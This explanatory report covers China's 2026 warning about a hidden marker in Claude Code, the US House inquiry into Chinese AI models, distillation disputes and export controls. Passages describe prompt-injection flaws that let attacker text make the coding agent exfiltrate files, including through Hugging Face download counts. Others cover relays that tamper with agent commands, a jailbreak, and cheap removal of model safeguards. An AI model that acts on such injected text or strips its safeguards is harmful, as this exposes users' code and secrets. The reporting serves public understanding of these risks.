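# China's "backdoor" warning about Claude Code and the US House inquiry into Chinese AI models (July 2026)

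## Background: coding agents, open-weight models and the bodies involved

On July 8, 2026, China's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), a government platform for software flaws, warned that Claude Code, a programming tool from the American AI company Anthropic, contained a "security backdoor". The same day, the American broadcaster CNBC reported that two committees of the US House of Representatives were investigating American companies that use Chinese AI models.

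The House inquiry was already ten weeks old by the shared date in July, so it did not begin as an answer to Beijing. The two chairmen announced it on April 29 in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), and the news outlet Semafor reported it that day in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). The first letters went to Airbnb, the short-term rental platform, and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

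### What a coding agent can reach

Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI program that reads files, writes code and runs commands for a developer. It runs on the developer's computer, usually with the developer's permissions, so it can open the same files the developer can, including those that hold passwords and access keys. A chatbot in a browser has access only to what somebody pastes or uploads. A coding agent can also use the command line, a text interface, to install software, delete a directory or copy a file to another machine. Anyone who installs such a program is trusting its maker with this access.

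Claude Code normally asks the user before it takes a risky step, but this safeguard has failed before. NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalog of software flaws, describes one failure. Claude Code had a list of commands it could run without asking, and before version 1.0.4 the list was too broad. An attacker who could get text into the model's input, for example through a document the developer asked it to read, could make Claude Code read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's approval.

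INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in the catalog of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a second, more unusual flaw. Until version 2.1.163, Claude Code could fetch any page on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, without asking. Anyone can upload files there, and the site counts how often each one is downloaded. An attacker could therefore plant instructions that made Claude Code fetch some of the attacker's files and not others, then read the stolen data from the download counts. INCIBE rated the flaw as medium in severity. Both flaws were mistakes unrelated to the code that Beijing objected to, but they show how easily a coding agent can leak data even when its maker doesn't intend it to.

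### The path of one request

When a developer asks Claude Code to find out why a login test fails, the program puts a system prompt in front of the request before sending it to the model. The system prompt contains the standing instructions and context that go with every request, including how the model should behave, which tools are available and the date. Because the model has no memory of earlier requests, the program also resends the conversation so far with each new one.

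Claude Code sends its requests to a server address called the base URL, which is Anthropic's by default. The model there often responds with an instruction to open a file or run a test. Claude Code carries it out on the developer's machine and sends the result back in the next request. After a few dozen rounds, a good part of the project's source code may have gone through Anthropic's servers. This involves no backdoor, since a model on a remote server can only work on text that reaches it. The question in any dispute about Claude Code is therefore what it sends beyond what the job requires, and whether the user knows.

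A developer can change the base URL. Large companies do this for ordinary reasons, such as sending all requests through their own server to keep records and control spending. The base URL can also point to a relay, a third-party server that passes requests on to a model, often to resell access to it. Relays matter in China because Anthropic blocks users and companies there. CBS News reported in *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) that people in the country can still reach Anthropic's products through VPNs or relays, which it calls "third-party proxy services".

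The two workarounds carry different risks. A VPN (virtual private network) disguises where a user's traffic comes from by sending it through another country, but each request stays encrypted until it reaches Anthropic. A relay decrypts the request, so a developer who uses one has to trust its operator as well as Anthropic. The operator can read and copy the source code in each request, send the request to a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, and change the answer on its way back, including the commands that Claude Code is about to run.

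When a developer sends a request through a relay, Anthropic sees only the relay's account and address, not the developer's. However, the relay usually passes on the system prompt unchanged. Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 hid a signal in the prompt's date line, and this marker is central to Beijing's complaint. Anthropic calls it an anti-abuse experiment and denies that it was a backdoor, according to *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute* (McCann, 2026).

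### Hosted access and open-weight models

Anthropic keeps Claude on servers that it controls or rents and does not publish the model itself. Customers' programs send requests to Claude through an application programming interface (API), an arrangement called hosted access. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), traces how this became the usual way for Chinese companies to release models. The best-known cases are DeepSeek and the technology group Alibaba, with its Qwen models. The search company Baidu turned to open weights after first keeping its models closed.

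A cloud company that did not make the model can also run it for paying customers. The same Chinese model can therefore reach an American business by three routes. In their letter to Airbnb, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published, the chairmen first asked which route the company had used for each model.

| Who runs the model | Where the prompts go | Who can alter the model | Who can withdraw it |
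|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer (hosted access) | To the developer | The developer, at any time | The developer, or a government with power over it |
| Another company | To that company | That company | That company |
| The user | Nowhere else, unless the user's own software sends them on | The user | Nobody, once the user has a copy |

The data column matters most for the House inquiry. On the day of the announcement, Moolenaar said that Chinese AI companies "could turn over data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere" if Beijing asked (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). This assumes that the developers collect such data. With hosted access they would, and the worry is then serious because Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. But the letter to Airbnb, which Moolenaar signed,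 was more careful and tied this risk to remote access through an API. Airbnb later told the investigators that it runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States. The Committees accepted that running the models in the country substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). If Airbnb's account is right, Alibaba receives nothing from this use of its model that it could hand over.

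Running a model locally does not remove every concern. The downloaded weights still include whatever the developer trained into them, such as a tendency to avoid certain political subjects or a vulnerability to malicious prompts. The owner can retrain the model but cannot find these behaviors just by reading the weights, which are billions of unlabeled numbers. Claude Code is easier to check because it is an ordinary program on the user's disk, and an expert with enough time can analyze its code.

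The freedom to alter a model also makes its origin hard to trace. In the joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November, the chairmen pointed out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Their inquiry had started with a possible example, the Composer 2 model, which Anysphere reportedly built on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. The chairmen put the cost of doing this to the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, at a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

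Anthropic can cut off a customer or a whole country overnight, but Alibaba cannot recall a Qwen model that Airbnb already has on its servers. A Chinese developer can still withhold the next version or attach conditions to it, and there are signs of this. According to the joint report, some big companies must now negotiate their own agreements with the developer before they can use its latest models commercially, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models. A business that relies on open weights is therefore safe from a sudden cutoff, but it may be left with an aging model.

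### The NVDB and the industry ministry

Neither the NVDB nor the House committees had the power on their own to order anyone to stop using the software they objected to. Their options beyond issuing warnings depended on the institutions around them.

The NVDB belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Reuters says the ministry operates the database, while a report carried by CBS News calls it "affiliated" with the ministry. Conventus Law (2019) describes two older Chinese vulnerability databases with similar names, the CNNVD and the CNVD, which other bodies run. Some English-language coverage of the July warning mixed up the abbreviations.

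Besides issuing warnings, the database takes in reports of flaws, which the law requires suppliers to make. In July 2021 the industry ministry, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued rules on vulnerabilities in network products. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) explains that the Cyberspace Administration coordinates the work and the industry ministry is in charge of general supervision. Suppliers must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry's platform within two days, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Linklaters notes that the duty extends to the Chinese subsidiaries of American groups. The ministries hold the power to punish, and another law firm, Garrigues, gives a maximum fine of 500,000 yuan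 under the 2021 rules for a supplier that fails to fix or report a flaw.

The ministry can also put informal pressure on companies. It once suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company had been slow to tell it about a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in much of the world's software. Chinese technology companies will have noticed the suspension, even though the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), which recounts the episode, could not establish which rule or contract clause the ministry had relied on.

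Some researchers distrust this arrangement. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese vulnerability policy, told The Record that military and intelligence institutions take part in these databases. He compared this to the United States requiring companies to report flaws to its civilian cybersecurity agency while the CIA and the NSA worked alongside that agency. This is a reason to be wary of what happens to the flaws companies report, but it has little bearing on whether a particular public warning is accurate.

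The NVDB's July 8 notice advised organizations and users to check their systems at once, uninstall the affected versions of Claude Code or upgrade to a clean one, and monitor their network traffic more closely. Anthropic does not offer its products in China, so the ministry had little power over the company. It had more influence over Chinese firms whose programmers used the tool anyway, and firms that depend on the ministry's goodwill may find such advice hard to ignore.

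### The two House committees

The House Committee on Homeland Security, chaired by Andrew Garbarino of New York, and the House Select Committee on China, chaired by John Moolenaar of Michigan, ran the inquiry together. Only the chairmen, both Republicans, signed the letter to Airbnb. The senior Democrats on the committees, Bennie Thompson and Ro Khanna, received copies.

Either chairman can issue a subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony, without a vote. The Homeland Security chairman must first notify the senior Democrat and, where practicable, consult him a day ahead, according to the *Rules of the Committee on Homeland Security for the 119th Congress* (2025) in the Congressional Record. The House Select Committee on China's *Rules of the Select Committee* give its chairman this power without conditions. If the recipient refuses to comply, only the full House can authorize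 enforcement, according to the law firm Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025).

The chairmen's April letter to Airbnb was a request, not a subpoena. It asked for eight sets of documents and answers by May 13, an in-person briefing by May 20, and the preservation of all related records in the meantime. Airbnb could legally have refused, though it would have known that a subpoena might come next.

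The letter also cited each committee's authority. The Select Committee's mandate covers the economic and technological threats that the Chinese Communist Party poses to the United States, so an inquiry into Chinese AI models clearly falls within it. The Homeland Security mandate fits less well, because the letter cites oversight of "all Government activities relating to homeland security", and a rental company's customer service is not a government activity.

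Of the two committees, only the Homeland Security Committee can take up bills, amend them and send them to the full House. The resolution that founded the Select Committee limited it to investigating and recommending policy, and the House renewed it in 2025 with a new mandate but still without legislative authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). The House gave it until December 31, 2026, to report its findings and proposals. Any ban or restriction on Chinese models would have to come from a law passed by both chambers or from an executive agency using its existing powers.

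## Distillation accusations and access restrictions, 2025 to June 2026

By the time Beijing issued its warning in July 2026, Anthropic had spent ten months tightening its rules against Chinese customers, partly because of distillation, the training of one AI model on another's outputs. An Anthropic engineer later said the hidden marker in Claude Code was meant to stop distillation and unauthorized resale, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026).

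### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher". For example, a lab that wants its model to get better at repairing software might send the teacher many thousands of prompts, each containing a broken program, and save the answers. The student then predicts each saved answer word by word, and training adjusts its weights slightly each time to make the teacher's next word more probable. After enough examples, the student can also repair programs that were not in the training set.

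A student model often learns more from the reasoning behind an answer than from the answer itself. Companies usually hide most of a model's reasoning from users, so a distiller may ask the teacher to write out its steps. *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lists this as a common method. Another is to have the teacher grade other models' answers and explain its criteria, so that the student's developer can use the grades as rewards in training.

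AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. When they do, the smaller model can learn from the larger one's internal calculations, such as the probability it gave to each possible word. Outsiders see only the words the model produced, so they generally need more answers to train a model to the same level. Some open-weight models have licenses that let anyone distill them.

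Distillation is a breach when the model's owner has not agreed to it. Eastland explains in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models* that American labs tolerate distillation for training small, less advanced systems, but their terms of use forbid using it to copy a leading model. A Chinese company that distills Claude also breaks a second rule, because Anthropic does not accept it as a customer. Whether it breaks American export law is a separate question. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model."

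The labs also make a safety argument. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a student model may pick up a teacher model's coding ability but little or none of its safety training. This is plausible, because answers to prompts about broken programs contain few refusals for the student to imitate. But the student's developer can add its own safety training, so the danger depends on the developer as well as on the copying.

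### Anthropic's bar on Chinese-owned companies

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic extended its existing ban on customers in China to Chinese-owned businesses abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) said that companies from restricted countries had kept using its services through foreign subsidiaries. The new rule excluded organizations that such companies controlled, wherever they operated, including any in which they owned more than 50 percent, directly or indirectly.

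The company's main reason was that Chinese businesses are legally required to assist the state's intelligence services. It feared that subsidiaries would use Claude to build applications for the Chinese military and distill it to compete with American companies. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss of revenue from the rule in the hundreds of millions. No American AI company had limited its sales to China in this way before, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

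Chinese demand for Claude continued after the ban, and a resale market developed to meet it. According to Lawfare, the buyers include professors, students, tech workers and developers, as well as AI companies that want to distill the model, and some buyers resell what they buy. In February 2026 Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. This makes it harder to tell who is behind any given request, which matters for the accusations that followed.

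### The February accusations

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China, TechInformed reported. OpenAI said it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from several American labs, according to Defense One (2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It described each campaign but did not break down the number of accounts by lab.

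| Lab | Exchanges alleged | What the prompts targeted | How Anthropic linked the traffic to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
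| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the lab's public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges, and the case against it is the most detailed. Anthropic says it caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The timing fits a lab that wants to train on the output of the best available model, though an ordinary customer might also switch quickly. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for less than one percent of the exchanges. The accusation against it depends on what its researchers asked for, including step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers.

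Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic's post contains no logs, addresses or account records. The post includes one sample prompt, which approximates those Anthropic had seen and asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic concedes that the prompt is harmless on its own, but argues that tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are a sign of distillation. This test is sensible, but only Anthropic has the data to apply it.

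Anthropic also concluded that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If so, their success does not show that US export controls on advanced chips, which Anthropic supports, have failed. The evidence does not establish that the labs depend on distillation to this extent. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favors sanctions against the labs, accepts that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one lab's development. Counts of exchanges measure how much a lab collected, but not how much its model improved as a result.

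### The White House memo of April 23

The US government took up the accusations on April 23, six days before the two House chairmen announced their inquiry. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models and using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

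The memo named no companies, as Defense One noted, and imposed no penalties. In it, the administration promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop defenses with them and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Coordination was difficult because the American labs compete with one another, and their lawyers were unsure how much the labs could share about distillation without breaking antitrust law. Just Security argued that the government should settle the question with formal guidance.

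The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name, and sent Beijing a formal message. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memo as part of a new round of technology controls and attributed them to American unease about China's progress, particularly its open-source models.

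Kratsios wrote that the government had information about the campaigns, but the public debate still depended on what the American labs had disclosed about themselves. On September 8, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI backed the accusations more firmly in a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, since at least late 2024.

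### The accusation against Alibaba

Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter dated June 10 to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) made the accusation public two weeks later. Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is well over the combined total for the other three labs.

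Anthropic presented the campaign as defiance of the White House memo, according to Eastland. By the letter's dates, the campaign began the day before the memo came out, though nearly all of it took place afterwards.

Spread evenly, the exchanges come to about 26 per account per day. A single task in Claude Code can take several dozen requests, so if each request counts as an exchange, the average account was no busier than that of a programmer who uses the tool daily. The volume is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and the case has to rest on the content of the prompts and the coordination between accounts.

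Some heavy traffic from a Chinese technology company could also come from ordinary staff use rather than distillation. In 虎嗅网's *Anthropic偷偷在Claude Code中植入了隐形代码，只为识别中国用户* (2026), an article on the business news site Huxiu, a Chinese blogger wrote that many large Chinese firms gave their staff access to Claude through internal relays. Engineers who used Claude this way for their daily work would have broken Anthropic's access rules without training a rival model. Anthropic had said that the volume, structure and focus of the February campaigns differed from normal use, and according to the letter, Alibaba's campaign resembled them. But Anthropic did not publish a breakdown for Alibaba like the one it had given for the other labs.

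Alibaba had no comment for Bloomberg and had not replied to the state-run *Global Times* when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is common, but that does not rebut the charge, which concerns fraudulent accounts and a lack of permission.

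China's commerce ministry replied more fully later in the year, after American officials made a further allegation against Moonshot in July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, the ministry argued that the accusations lacked evidence and that Chinese models had appeared too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. It added that many American companies distill Chinese models. That would differ from the alleged distillation of American models if the Chinese models are open-weight and their licenses allow it. The timing argument has some force, although a lab can shorten the delay by switching teacher models within a day, as MiniMax allegedly did.

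Anthropic had something to gain from the letter, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and cheaper Chinese models threatened its business. It asked Washington to penalize distillers, keep its controls on advanced chips and clarify the antitrust rules. Freifeld reported that the Commerce Department had held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, even though a government committee had judged the company a security risk.

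### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Two days after the date on the letter, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's own models. One was Mythos 5, its most powerful model, which Anthropic had offered to only a few customers because of the model's hacking ability. The other was Fable 5, a more limited version that Anthropic had released widely that week. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the most significant US step so far to restrict access to advanced AI models.

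The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Unlike Anthropic's September rule, which depended on who owned the customer, the order depended on each user's citizenship, which AI companies do not normally know. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

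Accounts of the reason for the order differ. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, wrote that the order reportedly came after Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, reported a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5. Both accounts may describe the same jailbreak, since Fable 5 is a restricted form of Mythos 5. Freifeld reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China and other countries could use the models.

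Anthropic complied but objected. It said that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that a demonstration had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no developer could release a new one. The order is also hard to reconcile with Wolf's view that querying a model does not export it, because customers could use Fable 5 only through queries.

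The controls lasted 18 days. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted them and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, gives the terms. Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and release plans for future models. In return, the company no longer needed an export license for either model. The department kept the right to reinstate the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

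### The account closures in late June

As Anthropic prepared to restore access for its permitted customers, users in China were losing their accounts. The blogger on 虎嗅网 wrote on July 1 that the company had closed nearly every Claude account in the country over the previous couple of days. He had lost one of his two subscriptions to Max, an expensive Claude plan, and expected to lose the other within days. He also said that users had found a tracking element in the emails notifying them of the closures.

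His post is good evidence that a wave of closures took place, but not of its size, because he gave no count of accounts and "nearly every" was his impression. He also did not show how Anthropic had chosen which accounts to close. The closures coincided with the agreement with the Commerce Department and with the discovery of the marker, which a Reddit user had just made public, but the timing alone does not establish that they were connected to either. The closures also affected people like the blogger, who was paying for his own subscriptions and whom nobody had accused of distillation.

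## Why American companies use Chinese models, and how the House inquiry began in April 2026

While Anthropic was trying to keep Chinese customers away from Claude, some American companies were building products on Chinese models for commercial reasons. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the two committee chairmen eventually acknowledged that Chinese open-weight models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization.

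### What the models cost

Companies that host AI models charge by the token, and they charge more for output (the text the model writes) than for input (the text it reads). *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models, and found that the average request had grown to more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens.

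A business that sends a million requests of that size each month uses about 6 billion input tokens and 400 million output tokens. The table shows what that volume costs at the current prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak hours | DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $8.00 | $1.32 | $0.66 |
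| Price per million output tokens | $40.00 | $3.96 | $1.98 |
| Cost of 6 billion input tokens | $48,000 | $7,920 | $3,960 |
| Cost of 400 million output tokens | $16,000 | $1,584 | $792 |
| Monthly bill | $64,000 | $9,504 | $4,752 |

DeepSeek's peak hours total 35 a week and fall in the evening and at night in the United States. An American company whose staff work office hours would therefore pay the off-peak rate, and its bill would be about a thirteenth of the Claude bill. Anthropic and DeepSeek both charge much less for input that the model has recently read, which lowers the cost of using coding agents because they resend so much text. If five sixths of the input were repeated, the Claude bill would drop to about $25,000 and the DeepSeek bill to about $1,600, not counting Anthropic's surcharge for storing the text.

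This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's price advantage. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical work, and few companies would use it for simple tasks such as changing a holiday booking. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $4 per million input tokens, half as much as Fable but still six times DeepSeek's off-peak rate. A cheaper model can also use more tokens on the same task or need more attempts. The price gap has also narrowed since Anthropic charged $10 for input and $50 for output on the previous version of Fable, and DeepSeek offered V4 Pro for $0.435 and $0.87.

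The DeepSeek prices are for hosted access, so getting the lowest advertised price means sending prompts to DeepSeek, which is the data risk that worried the Committees. A company that wants to keep its data in the United States has to run the model itself or pay another company to do so, and its costs then depend on the price of computing and how busy it keeps the servers.

### A model that others can retrain

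Cursor wanted a model it could retrain, which ruled out Claude. According to the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it tested candidate models on their programming knowledge and their ability to predict Cursor's own code and track changing information. It also considered how efficiently each model would run. It chose Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has just over a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token.

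The researchers first trained Kimi further on a large dataset, mostly code. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and training made its better solutions more likely. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that Kimi accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

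Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 44.2 for its predecessor, and Cursor said it was comparable to the best systems on public tests. These scores reflect Cursor's training as well as Kimi's original ability, so they are only indirect evidence of how good Chinese models are. Stanford HAI found that Chinese models seemed to have caught up with or overtaken their global counterparts, whereas a speaker for Brookings, a Washington think tank, said they generally lagged behind the best American ones. A business may not mind using a slightly weaker model if it can handle routine work.

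American developers also offered few open-weight models of comparable size. VentureBeat noted that Meta had delayed the largest version of Llama 4 and that Google's largest Gemma 3 model had 27 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, about a sixth as many as Kimi. Parameter counts are a rough guide to quality, but they help explain why Cursor chose a Chinese model. Nvidia released a stronger American candidate, Nemotron 3 Super, on March 11, eight days before Composer 2 came out. Cursor later built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5 as well, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

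### How the two cases became public

Lung (2025), in *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app*, reported that Airbnb's customer service agent used 13 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in an interview that the company relied heavily on Qwen: "It's very good. It's also fast and cheap." Airbnb also used OpenAI's latest models, but not much in production, because faster and cheaper ones were available.

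In their letter to Airbnb six months later, the chairmen quoted "fast and cheap" but left out "very good". They wrote that Airbnb relied on Qwen "over American alternatives", which is a fair reading of Chesky's remark about OpenAI, but they did not mention that American models were among the 13. Airbnb had said the previous October that the agent reduced the number of users who needed a human representative by 15 percent.

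When Cursor launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, it said it had trained a "base model" further but did not say which one. Within hours, a developer who posts on X as Fynn found out by sending Cursor's traffic through a server on his own machine, much as a relay operator could. The outgoing request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Fynn wrote "At least rename the model ID" in a post that drew 2.6 million views. VentureBeat reported that Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception and that the company soon blocked it again.

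Robinson confirmed the connection within hours. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, said it was "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi at launch. Moonshot did not object, and said Cursor had used the model through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. Kimi's license permits commercial use, although VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met its attribution requirements at first.

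The announcement of the House inquiry described Composer 2 as "reportedly" built on a Moonshot model, although Cursor had already confirmed this by naming Kimi in its own technical report. Cursor did not disclose it at launch. As possible reasons, VentureBeat pointed to Cursor's valuation of almost $30 billion, which rested partly on its reputation as a research company, and to the sensitivity of Chinese technology among business and government customers. Both explanations are plausible but speculative.

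### What the April 29 letters asked for

In December 2025, the chairmen and other Republicans had urged the Department of War to list DeepSeek and 16 other firms as Chinese military companies, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. One of the committee's subcommittees held a hearing on Chinese AI and robotics in March. In the April letters, the chairmen turned to the American customers of Chinese AI companies.

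Both companies had the same deadlines in May. The chairmen asked Airbnb for any board presentations that compared Chinese models with others, even on speed or cost. They also asked how much customer data Chinese models had processed each month, both on Airbnb's own servers and through Alibaba's hosting. If Airbnb had not checked the models' weights for backdoors, it had to say whether anyone had discussed that decision and hand over the messages.

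The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) made six sets of requests to Anysphere, Cursor's parent company. The chairmen asked about its dealings with Chinese companies and investors and the alternatives to Kimi it had considered. They requested its contracts with every company that handled users' code, along with internal messages about whether and when to disclose the model's origin. They also asked what Anysphere was doing to inform users of a model's country of origin while the model was processing their data.

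Anysphere received more probing questions because its product Cursor, like Claude Code, can read a customer's source code, including the parts that control passwords and encryption. Cursor had more than a million daily users, and more than half of the Fortune 500 had adopted it. The chairmen noted that Anysphere's public materials did not show FedRAMP authorization, the US government's security approval for cloud services. That is a reasonable concern if federal agencies or defense contractors use Cursor, but it would apply equally if Composer 2 were built on an American model.

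### The case against Chinese models

The chairmen argued that American companies should not build on stolen technology. Moonshot was one of the three labs Anthropic had accused in February, and the White House had since condemned distillation campaigns. In their letter to Anysphere, the chairmen repeated the labs' warning about missing safeguards and added that nobody can take back a model's abilities once a lab has released its weights.

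This argument was stronger against Cursor than against Airbnb, although the chairmen did not show how much Kimi K2.5 had gained from distilling Claude. Anthropic did not accuse Alibaba of distilling Claude until June, and it said the campaign had begun only a week before the letters went out. Airbnb had been using Qwen since at least the previous October. The chairmen could only ask Airbnb whether it had looked into where Qwen's training data came from.

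Their second argument concerned Chinese law. The House Homeland Security Committee cited the 2017 intelligence law and also China's Cybersecurity Law, which requires companies to give the police "technical support and assistance". The chairmen conceded that a single prompt may reveal little, but warned that many prompts together could expose a company's business methods or security design. The danger depends on who receives the prompts, and the chairmen's requests for contracts and server locations were well suited to finding out where Fireworks and Cursor's other suppliers sent the data.

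The letter to Airbnb based its censorship concern on Chinese rules from 2023 that require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The chairmen feared that American developers would unknowingly pass Beijing's controls on to their users. This would matter much more in a news or education product than in an agent that cancels reservations. The chairmen also claimed that politically sensitive words in a prompt could make a model write less secure code, which would be a serious problem for a programming tool. Their evidence concerned DeepSeek. They attributed "identical structural vulnerabilities" to Qwen because Alibaba is subject to the same rules, but two labs can follow the same rules and train very different models.

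Finally, the chairmen warned Anysphere of a growing risk that American business, government and the defense industry would come to rely on software shaped by Beijing's aims. They told Airbnb that companies adopting Chinese models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". Their concern about dependence would apply even if no data left the country and no model contained a backdoor. Airbnb would probably find it easier than Cursor to stop using Chinese models, because Airbnb's agent already combined 13 models, while Cursor had put most of its training effort into a version of Kimi.

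### From 1 percent to 30 percent

To show how fast this dependence was growing, the chairmen wrote that Chinese models had reportedly gone from about 1 percent of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to about 30 percent at the end of 2025. They cited a post by Farhan Kabir on the blogging site Medium. The numbers almost certainly come from the OpenRouter study by Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In that study, Chinese open-weight models had a weekly share as low as 1.2 percent in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in some weeks of the following year.

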